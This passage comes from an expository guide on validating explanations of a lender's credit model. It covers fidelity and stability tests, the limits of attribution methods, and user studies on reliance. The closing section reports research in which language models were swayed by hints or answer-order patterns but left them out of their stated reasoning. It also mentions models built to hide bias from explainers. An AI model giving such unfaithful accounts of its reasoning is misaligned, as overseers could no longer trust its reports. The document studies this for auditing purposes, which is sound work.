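The ranking is sometimes the wrong source for the reasons. If a fixed rule led to the refusal, such as one that excludes anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the commentary requires the lender to disclose that fact. If the applicant passed the scoring but an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score was inconclusive and an officer decided, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. A lender that lets officers overrule its score therefore needs a record of their reasons. A lender also cannot rely on the list of factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, which a separate law may require it to send, because that list does not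 explain the lender's own decision.

### Three texts from one result

The lender chooses approved customers as its comparison group. The applicant needs the reasons, the recorded figures and a target:

> We declined your application mainly because your debts are high, and partly because your income is low. We based this on debts of £18,000, including a £6,000 car loan, and an income of £19,000 a year. If either figure is wrong, please tell us and we will look at your application again. We would have approved it if your debts had been £13,000 and everything else had been the same.

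The letter leaves out the 15 and 9 points because the applicant can do nothing with them. It mentions the car loan so that the applicant can spot the mistake.

The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the score, so the screen shows how far the case is from the limit and what to check:

> The applicant's predicted risk is 30%, which is above the 20% limit. The average for approved customers is 6%. Debts account for 15 points of the difference from that average, and income accounts for 9. The debt figure comes from a credit agency file dated 2 March. You should confirm that the listed loans are still open before you send the refusal. You should refer the case if the applicant disputes a figure or has income that the form does not cover.

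The validator needs enough detail to repeat the calculation and challenge the choices behind it:

> Explanation tool 2.1 produced this explanation of a prediction by credit model 4.2. It uses Shapley values, in percentage points of predicted risk, measured against 1,000 approved customers from 2025 (stored sample A). The tool filled in missing inputs with values from the whole sample. The predicted risk was 6% with neither income nor debts, 12% with income only, 18% with debts only and 30% with both. Income therefore accounts for 9 points of the 24-point increase, and debts for 15. Against the national sample, income accounts for 11 points and debts for 9, so the main reason changes from debts to income. In the counterfactual, debts of £13,000 give a predicted risk of 19.6%, with all other inputs unchanged.

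## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The letter, the officer's screen and the validator's record all rely on the same explanation tool, so if the tool misdescribes the model, all three will be wrong. The validator has to test the tool for fidelity, meaning whether its explanations match how the model works, and for stability, meaning whether the same or nearly the same application gets the same explanation each time. Both tests are needed because a tool that gave high debts as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

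### Changing the inputs

The most direct test of fidelity is to change the inputs that an explanation names and see how far the prediction moves. The lender's written requirement includes this test. In the worked refusal, the tool gave debts 15 points and income 9. If the validator replaces the applicant's debts with those of approved customers, the predicted risk falls from 30% to an average of 12%. Replacing the income instead lowers it to 18%. Debts have the larger effect, which agrees with the tool's ranking. The tool would have failed if the risk had barely moved, or if an input missing from the explanation had moved it further.

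This test can wrongly fail a good explanation when two inputs contain the same information. If the file also contains monthly repayments, the model's output may still reflect heavy borrowing after the validator has changed the debts. This is another reason to change related inputs together.

Another version, called remove and retrain, deletes the top-ranked inputs from the data, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often use post hoc explanations where they have no access to the underlying model. In those cases they can't run this test. The test also examines a new model, which may have learned to rely on substitutes for the deleted inputs, rather than the one that declined the applicant.

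Both versions show only that a model uses an input. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) reviews results in which popular methods systematically assigned importance to inputs unrelated to the outcome. This can happen even when the explanation is faithful. Suppose one branch wrongly adds rent to all its customers' debts. The branch a customer uses is unrelated to repayment, but a good model would use it to correct the debt figure, so changing the branch would change the prediction. A developer might wrongly conclude from the explanation that the branch's customers are riskier, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

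### Running the explanation again

The validator can test stability by running the tool many times on one application, which reveals any variation from random sampling. The validator can also alter the application slightly. If debts rise from £18,000 to £18,100 and the predicted risk stays near 30%, the main reason the tool gives should not switch from debts to income.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure for the second kind of test. For a case x, a search looks for the nearby case x′ that gives the largest value of

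‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

where E is the list of shares in the explanation. A high value means that a small change in the case can produce a large change in the explanation. They trained random forests on several standard datasets, sampled 200 test cases from each and searched for the worst neighbour of each case under LIME and SHAP. Some nearly identical cases received considerably different explanations.

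Another test used a network that classifies photographs and a method that highlights influential pixels. The network gave a picture of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 before an almost invisible alteration and 0.7307 afterwards, yet the highlighted pixels were very different. Across the experiments, methods that alter inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, tended to be less stable than methods that use the slope of the model's output.

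Because the search looks for the worst neighbour, these results don't show how often an ordinary applicant would get a different reason. The measure also has no ideal value, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods.

An unstable explanation may also be a correct account of an unstable model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be more stable than its model depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see erratic behaviour, while someone trying to understand why borrowers default needs the factors that the model uses consistently. A loan refusal letter is closer to the first case because it has to describe what the lender actually did. If the model is erratic, the lender should fix the model rather than smooth the explanation.

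*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that approximating a complex model with a simpler one makes explanations unstable, and that no correction can remove this instability. That is a fair criticism of LIME but too strong for post hoc methods in general. Calculating Shapley values over every set of inputs eliminates sampling noise. Krishna and colleagues did this for models with seven inputs, which have only 128 such sets. Sensitivity to small changes in the application is harder to remove.

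### Comparing methods

A validator can also run two explanation methods on the same refusal. Suppose SHAP ranks debts, income and time in the job as the top three inputs, while LIME ranks debts, missed payments and income. Debts and income are on both lists, so what Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement is 2/3. Only debts have the same position on both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Their other measures show whether the methods agree on the direction of each input's effect, or on the order of inputs the user has selected.

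Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. One was a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

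Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They mostly justified their choices by a method's theory or publication date, its reputation for working well on tabular data, or whether the explanation matched their intuition. Only 14 people answered a question about how they resolve disagreements in their own work. Of these, 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them, and only two people mentioned measuring fidelity.

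Choosing an explanation because it matches intuition is risky. If a model penalises people for applying at 3 a.m. and only one of two explanation methods shows this, a validator who trusts the more sensible-looking explanation will discard the one that reveals the fault.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME measures the effect of small changes to the applicant's data, while SHAP compares the applicant with a group. Agreement between them is only weak evidence that their explanations match the model, since both methods can share a flaw. Comparing them is most useful for finding refusals that somebody should examine by hand.

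### Scrambling the model and planting an answer

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes. For a simple formula such as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the pair of weights is one explanation, so changing the weights changes the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a network's output. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

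Some methods produced much the same map regardless. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and notes that they had done well on other measures of quality. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. It adds that numerical comparisons sometimes detected a difference between maps that looked alike, so a validator should decide in advance which measure to rely on.

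Whether a method fails can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects and trained each network to identify only one of them, so the correct map was known. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

The lender can run the same kind of test by shuffling the records of which past borrowers defaulted, training a copy of the model on the shuffled data and explaining the same refusals again. If the reasons look the same, they reveal little about what the real model learned. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares two models on tabular breast cancer data. One was 96% accurate and the other, trained on random labels, was 36% accurate, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement,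 because an explanation can change when the model changes and still describe it wrongly.

A more demanding check is to test the tool on a model whose workings the validator already knows. In a copy of the credit model, the validator could add a rule that raises the predicted risk by 15 percentage points for anyone who applies between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. The tool should then list the time of application as a factor for those applicants. Unlike most of the other checks, this one has a known right answer. But a tool that finds an obvious planted rule may still miss a subtler pattern that the model learned itself, so the validator should also plant rules that depend on two inputs together.

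### What a share cannot reveal

A faithful explanation can still be useless for a particular question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for questions about what would happen if an input changed. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP has:

- **Completeness:** this is another name for local accuracy, so the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the comparison group's average.
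- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes values outside that neighbourhood. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. The outputs of decision-tree models change in steps, so the exact theorem does not cover them, but these models can approximate the same shapes.

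Someone might use only the shares to judge whether lower debts would reduce the applicant's risk. Sensitivity is the chance that they answer "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is the chance that they answer "no" when that is correct, each calculated for the model that makes it lowest. By the theorem, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 50% for both, so the shares guarantee nothing better than guessing.

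Two invented models that use only debts show why:

| Debts | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| £17,000 | 28% | 32% |
| £18,000 (the applicant) | 30% | 30% |
| £19,000 | 32% | 28% |
| Average for approved customers | 6% | 6% |
| Share given to debts | 24 points | 24 points |

Paying off £1,000 would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but the explanation is the same for both. The proof shows that such a pair can always be constructed.

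Explanations might work better on real models than on constructed ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three sets of images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 cases. They then tested whether the shares could predict which way the output would move and which inputs it was sensitive to. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

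Shapley values still correctly divide up the difference between the applicant and the comparison group, but the theorem means that the lender must not base advice on those shares. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it with changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. The lender already used this approach for the £13,000 target in its letter, which came from running the model with lower debts.

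### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

These tests work best when the tool's developers want it to be right. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered applications, many of which look unlike any real one. A dishonest developer can change how the model treats these artificial cases without changing its decisions about real people. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build models whose bias neither method revealed. A validator can guard against this by reading the code and comparing the model's decisions on real applications.

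An applicant cannot do either. AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* reports a proof by two French researchers, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, that nobody can rely on a single explanation from a remote system. They compare such a system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race but tells them they are wearing the wrong shoes. People who could compare notes would be more likely to catch the bouncer, because they might find someone who got in wearing the same shoes.

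Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations fail in such situations even without deceit. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it. The bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest, and it can get one by choosing among several reasonable options:

- **The method.** For one person's predicted income, SHAP gave a large share to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest to capital gains.
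- **The settings.** For each person in the German credit data, a single method could produce more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- **The model.** Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of predictions but could give different explanations for the same patient.
- **The comparison group.** Changing it could move almost the whole share from one input to another.

An outside examiner cannot easily dispute the bank's choice of explanation, because a complicated model has no single true reason to check it against. The examiner must be able to run the model to find out whether the explanations relate to it at all. But Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates for men and women.

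This is convincing as advice to regulators, but less convincing as a case against explaining refusals to applicants, who cannot run the model and would otherwise not learn that the lender had counted £18,000 of debts. Some statements about a decision can also be verified even when it has no unique reason. If the lender says "We would have approved it if your debts had been £13,000", an examiner can check that against the model in seconds.

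The lender also has less freedom if it must commit to its method, settings and comparison group before it sees any refusals, or if a regulator sets them. It would still have some freedom because it designs the model. Bordt and colleagues expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* adds that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is true of LIME's straight-line formula, but not of a counterfactual found by running the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* sets a higher standard, under which people can contest a decision only if they have enough information to demand its reversal.

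Fidelity alone does not meet that standard. The applicant's letter could pass every test described so far and still defend a bad decision, because the model did use debts of £18,000. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that the usual explanations reveal only an error somewhere among similar cases, and they rank how much each kind can prove. A LIME explanation that conflicts with sound common sense proves only that some predicted risk nearby is inaccurate. A counterfactual can prove slightly more because it can show that the model makes a wrong decision about some similar applicant. The better evidence they propose, such as proof of the true debts, works on a lender that wants to follow its own principles. They leave open what to do about a lender that doesn't, the case that worries Bordt and colleagues.

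### 870 reruns out of 1,000

Suppose the lender is testing an early version of its tool, which draws a new group of 50 approved customers for every run. One letter gives debts as the main reason for a refusal. The lender requires in writing that the top reason match the letter in at least 95 of 100 reruns, but it matches in only 88.

To see whether this was bad luck, the validator runs the explanation 1,000 times. Debts come first in 870 runs (87%) and income in the other 130. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 89%. This is well below the required 95%, so the explanation fails. The requirement allows four failures among 200 refusals. If the validator finds nine failures, the lender cannot use the model with this tool and has four main options.

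The lender could use the same comparison group every time, which would stop the result varying between runs. But if it stored a single group of 50, there would be about a 13% chance that the tool would rank income first with that group. Every rerun would then repeat that answer, and the tool would pass even though it would give a different reason with most other groups. The lender therefore needs a larger group as well. If the choice of customers is the only source of variation, the tool would rank debts first about 99% of the time with groups of 200, and almost always with groups of 1,000.

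If the top reason keeps switching between total debts and monthly repayments, the lender could group these related inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely related inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two equally accurate models exist, one relying more on debts and the other on repayments. A faithful ranking has to put debts first for one model and repayments first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by not placing either input above the other, which makes it incomplete. Grouping the inputs does this, so the letter no longer shows which of the two mattered more. This kind of instability appears when the lender retrains its model, so rerunning the tool on one version will not reveal it.

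The lender could also replace the model with a readable points score, which would pass the rerun test every time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training an opaque model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. That might make the model simpler to describe, but the methods could agree on a wrong explanation, so the validator would still have to test fidelity.

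The last option is to limit how the lender uses the model. *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* (2026) sets such limits by scoring the evidence on explanations from 0 to 1, including their fidelity, stability and how well people understand them. It blocks high-risk systems that score below 0.70 and critical systems that score below 0.75. Lower-risk systems that miss their thresholds can continue only in a test environment. However, the score is a weighted total, so clear wording could make up for poor fidelity. The lender's own requirement is safer because an explanation has to meet every condition.

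The lender could rerun the explanation for every refusal and send a case to an officer if the results vary by more than a set limit. When debts and income are nearly tied as reasons, the officer's letter could name both without calling either the main reason, provided the written requirement allows for ties. If 5% of the lender's 12,000 refusals a year needed an officer and each took 15 minutes, officers would spend 150 hours a year on them.

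## Testing whether an explanation helps its readers

Suppose the lender's explanation tool passes all the validator's tests and the letter correctly gives high debts as the main reason. The applicant may still not notice that the £18,000 includes a car loan they have repaid. The loan officer may see a sensible reason on the screen and confirm the refusal without opening the file. To find such failures, the lender has to watch what people do with its explanations.

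### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation that differ in cost and in what they can show.

At the most realistic level, real users do the real task. For example, a lender could have loan officers decide applications with and without explanations, then count their mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the tool's explanations with ones that people have written. Testing at this level gives the strongest evidence, but only about that task and those users, and it is expensive. If 20 officers each spent two days on the test at €40 an hour, their time alone would cost €12,800.

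The next level of testing involves people but gives them a simpler task. Members of the public might read an application and an explanation, then predict the model's output or say what would have to change for the model to approve the application. These tests cost less and allow larger samples. They show whether people can follow an explanation, but not how an officer with 40 files waiting would use it.

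The cheapest level of testing involves no people. The tester measures a proxy for clarity, such as the depth of a decision tree, which software can check on every case. The lender's limit of four reasons per letter uses a proxy of this kind. The result is evidence about readers only if earlier experiments have shown that the measured property helps them.

### What to measure

| Measure | Meaning | A test at the lender |
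|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Readers know what the explanation says and what it leaves open | Applicants state the main reason for a refusal |
| Prediction | Readers can work out what the model would do | Officers estimate the risk for a new file before they see it |
| Error detection | Readers notice wrong outputs | Officers review files with known errors |
| Appropriate reliance | Readers accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones | The lender reports both rates for its officers |
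| Ability to contest | Affected people can find a mistake and get someone to review it | Applicants spot a wrong figure and say what they would do |
| Satisfaction | Readers like or trust the explanation | Readers give a rating from 1 to 7 |

*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its correct outputs that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. For example, an officer may distrust the model but still follow it because the queue is long.

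### What applicants read into an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested how well 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, understood explanations of decisions about raising credit card limits. Some saw attributions, and others saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change with each input. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of them, and for the other six the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

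People who saw attributions with only a brief note got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, but 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. They could read the chart but could not tell when it lacked the information needed to answer a question.

Xuan and colleagues had earlier interviewed nine people to see how such mistakes arise. Four treated an input's share as a guide to what would happen if the input increased, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unsafe. Counterfactuals led seven people to assume, also mistakenly, that whatever had to change was the most important reason for the original score. A reader could draw the same conclusion from the £13,000 target in the lender's letter.

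Showing people several explanations together did not reliably correct these beliefs. A chatbot that told them why the explanation could not answer their question, and then supplied one that could, worked better. In a later test without the chatbot, people who had practised with it recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about attributions. However, all the participants were judging strangers' applications, and someone who has just been refused a loan might read more carefully or be too anxious to take much in.

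### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Satisfaction ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they may not reflect a large improvement in understanding. In the same experiment, people who had used the chatbot did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than non-users did. A restricted version that only pointed out an explanation's limits raised recognition of unanswerable questions about attributions by 21 percentage points, but its users rated the attributions as less detailed. A lender that relied on ratings might have rejected this version.

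A more direct test is to give readers an empty explanation. The lender might write, "We declined your application because our assessment showed that we should decline it." Researchers call this a placebic explanation, a term from a 1978 psychology paper by Ellen Langer and colleagues.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments with empty explanations. In one, on a system that recommended healthy choices, they changed people's reported trust just as real explanations did. In another, people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when given an empty explanation than when given none. But a further study found that empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. Performance tests can show the difference between empty and real explanations. In earlier work by the same team on chess puzzles, people did significantly better on tests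 after explanations they could act on than after empty ones.

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When an explanation was added, they answered 48.8% correctly but were more confident.

The lender should still record readers' satisfaction, because people may not finish a letter that irritates them. It shouldn't count a high rating as evidence that they understood the letter.

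### Do explanations improve decisions?

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's output improves people's performance only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, people who saw an AI's output with an explanation performed 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw only the output. If officers' accuracy typically varied by ten percentage points, the improvement would be less than one point. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 in the most reliable ones, too small to distinguish from zero. Haag found no significant difference between the effects of attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

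An average effect near zero can result from two opposite effects cancelling out. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer law school admission questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

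For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were easy to see. Participants' opinions were again misleading. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations written by a person called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

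Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined how explanations affect how often people abandon a correct judgement for a wrong AI recommendation, using an experiment in which 200 people classified prices. Explanations directly reduced these switches. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led people to assign it more of the responsibility, and both perceptions were associated with more switches. The experiment randomly assigned explanations but not these perceptions, so the evidence that the perceptions caused switches is weaker.

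Readable models have a similar problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a formula with two inputs best predicted the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, even though following it would have made them more accurate.

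The last case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. An officer working through a queue may miss something like the asthma rule, which a specialist might find by studying a readable model.

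Presenting arguments on both sides is another possible remedy. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. Their figures imply that people caught about 47% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 42% with an argument for the answer and 53% with arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences may be due to chance.

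Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. A tester who wants to know whether people notice mistakes should measure the share of wrong outputs that people catch.

### Professionals

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, so their results may not apply to trained loan officers. Expertise seems to help in some cases. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' decisions were also wrong, compared with 75.5% of the online workers'. When the AI added only written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

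Wrong advice can also mislead doctors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% after correct AI advice and fell by 7% after incorrect advice. The experiment tested advice in general, not explanations.

Explanations can also help people catch errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people who had misread a radiology report sometimes reached the right answer after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction that was also wrong, perhaps because the explanation made them reconsider. The lender still has to check whether its own explanations help people catch errors.

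### 200 loan files

Suppose the lender tests its officers on 200 past applications, and a careful review has since established the right decision for each. The model gets 160 right and 40 wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 160 | 136 (85%) | 148 (92.5%) |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 40 | 20 (50%) | 14 (35%) |
| Right decisions, of 200 | 156 (78%) | 162 (81%) |

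Explanations raise officers' accuracy from 78% to 81% because officers reject fewer correct outputs, but over-reliance also rises, from 50% to 65%. Officers would be right 80% of the time if they accepted every output unread, so 81% accuracy is weak evidence that they are checking the outputs.

With only 40 wrong outputs, the fall from 20 to 14 could be chance. The lender would need about 170 judgements of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 50% to 35%. Several officers could judge the same files, though this gives somewhat less information than new files would. The lender could also scramble the reasons on a few files without telling the officers, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did with clinicians. If officers accepted those outputs as often as outputs with intact reasons,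 the explanations would be working as placebos.

If a larger trial confirmed the rates in the table, whether explanations help would depend on how the outputs are used. With explanations, readers reject 12 fewer correct outputs but accept six more errors. Explanations would then do more harm than good wherever accepting an error is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a correct output.

For a tool that sorts internal post, the two mistakes are probably about equally serious, so the manager should keep the explanations for the higher accuracy.

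If the lender is counting on officers to catch the model's mistakes in credit decisions, the chief risk officer should assume that 26 of every 40 errors will get past them, and set the residual risk accordingly. The lender could flag unusual files, show officers the arguments on both sides or have them record their own view first, and then repeat the test. If detection stays at 35%, the lender needs another control, such as checking the debts of every declined applicant against a fresh credit file. Regulators have doubts about human review too. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, put more weight on overall accountability.

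The result would not justify withholding reasons from applicants, who have a right to them and use them for a different purpose. It also would not show whether explanations help developers and validators. The lender should test that by planting faults in a model and counting how many the developers and validators find.

### A test plan for the refusal letter

Expert opinion is not enough to approve a letter. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who assessed explanations against the GDPR disagreed about whether one type was intelligible or "hardly helpful". They expected ordinary consumers to struggle with it. The lender can test its letter on the public in six steps:

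1. The head of lending writes down what readers must be able to do, and sets the pass marks before anyone sees a result.
2. The lender recruits 300 people who have recently applied for credit, including some who find numbers or official English difficult. It assigns 100 at random to the current letter, 100 to the new one and 100 to an empty one that says only that the application did not meet its criteria. Real applicants never receive the empty letter.
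3. Each person gets a page describing an invented applicant's finances and the matching letter, then does the same for a second applicant. One letter counts a loan that the page shows as repaid. The other is correct, so that people who always report an error do not pass.
4. Everyone answers the questions below with the letter in front of them. Each question allows the answer "the letter does not say".
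5. Participants rate the letter last, and the rating does not count towards a pass. If the empty letter gets much the same rating as the new one, the lender should ignore the ratings.
6. If the new letter fails, the lender rewrites it and tests it on different people.

| Question | Right answer | Pass mark for the new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse? | Mainly because of high debts | 85% |
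| Is any figure wrong? | The debts include a repaid loan | 80% find it, and at most 10% report an error in the correct letter |
| What would you do about a wrong figure? | Tell the lender and ask it to look again | 80% |
| Would a £3,000 pay rise have led to approval? | The letter does not say | 70% |
| If you cut your debts to £13,000, will the lender approve you next year? | The letter does not say | 70% |

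With 100 readers per letter, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. The 70% marks are demanding because they are slightly above the best result that Xuan and colleagues achieved. At the $6.10 they paid each person, 300 participants would cost $1,830, though people who have recently applied for credit may be harder to recruit.

The lender should then measure what real applicants do. Suppose it checks 500 refused files and finds a serious error in 15. At that rate, about 360 of its 12,000 refusals a year contain one. If applicants' challenges lead to only 90 corrections, three-quarters of the errors remain uncorrected. Interviews with some of the affected applicants could show whether they missed the mistake or noticed it and gave up.

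The lender could also spend a year sending each recipient one of two lawful versions of the letter, chosen at random. Each version would reach about 180 people whose files contain a serious error. If one version led to 45 corrections and the other to 72, the lender would have good evidence that the second better helps people contest a wrong decision.

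## Language models, agents and systems bought from others

The lender's tests so far suit a model that takes the same few inputs for every applicant and returns one number. Suppose the lender buys an assistant built on a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The assistant works as an agent, fetching the credit file, reading the bank statements the applicant uploaded and writing a memo that recommends approval or refusal. Its memo on the declined applicant reads, "Refuse. Debts of £18,000 are too high for an income of £19,000." A loan officer can understand this at once, but the memo does not prove that the debts led to the recommendation.

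### Where the lender's tests break down

The lender's written requirement has the validator replace a named input with the middle value among approved applicants, but a bank statement has no middle value. The meaning of its words also depends on context. "Settled" next to a loan usually means that the borrower repaid it, but in an email it may mean that two people agreed on a price. The validator could delete words one by one and see whether the recommendation changes, but a list of influential words from a 40-page file would not give the applicant a reason they could check.

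The same input can also produce different text, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and a random draw chooses among the likely ones, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain. When the validator reran the explanation tool on the scoring model, the main reason sometimes changed but the 30% did not. With the assistant, the recommendation itself may change. If 100 runs on the applicant's file produce 83 refusals and 17 approvals, a letter that gives only the debts as the reason leaves out the role of chance. Agents add to the problem because they work in steps. If an agent takes ten steps, and each independently comes out the same way in 95% of runs, all ten will do so in only about 60% of runs.

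A correct output is also harder to define. A lender can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but there is no single right version of a memo. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which found no established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI or assessing their fairness. SR 26-2, the American guidance on model risk, excludes generative AI.

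Most firms cannot afford to train a large language model, so they use someone else's without seeing its weights (parameters) or training data. Publishing the weights would solve only part of this problem, because the model's behaviour would still be hard to assess.

### The model's own account

The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text and can leave out something that changed the answer. Researchers test its accuracy by deliberately introducing something to influence the answer and checking whether the model's account includes it.

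In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Both models are out of date, but later experiments use much the same design.

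Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the answers that a hint had changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a long, careful-looking memo should not reassure the lender.

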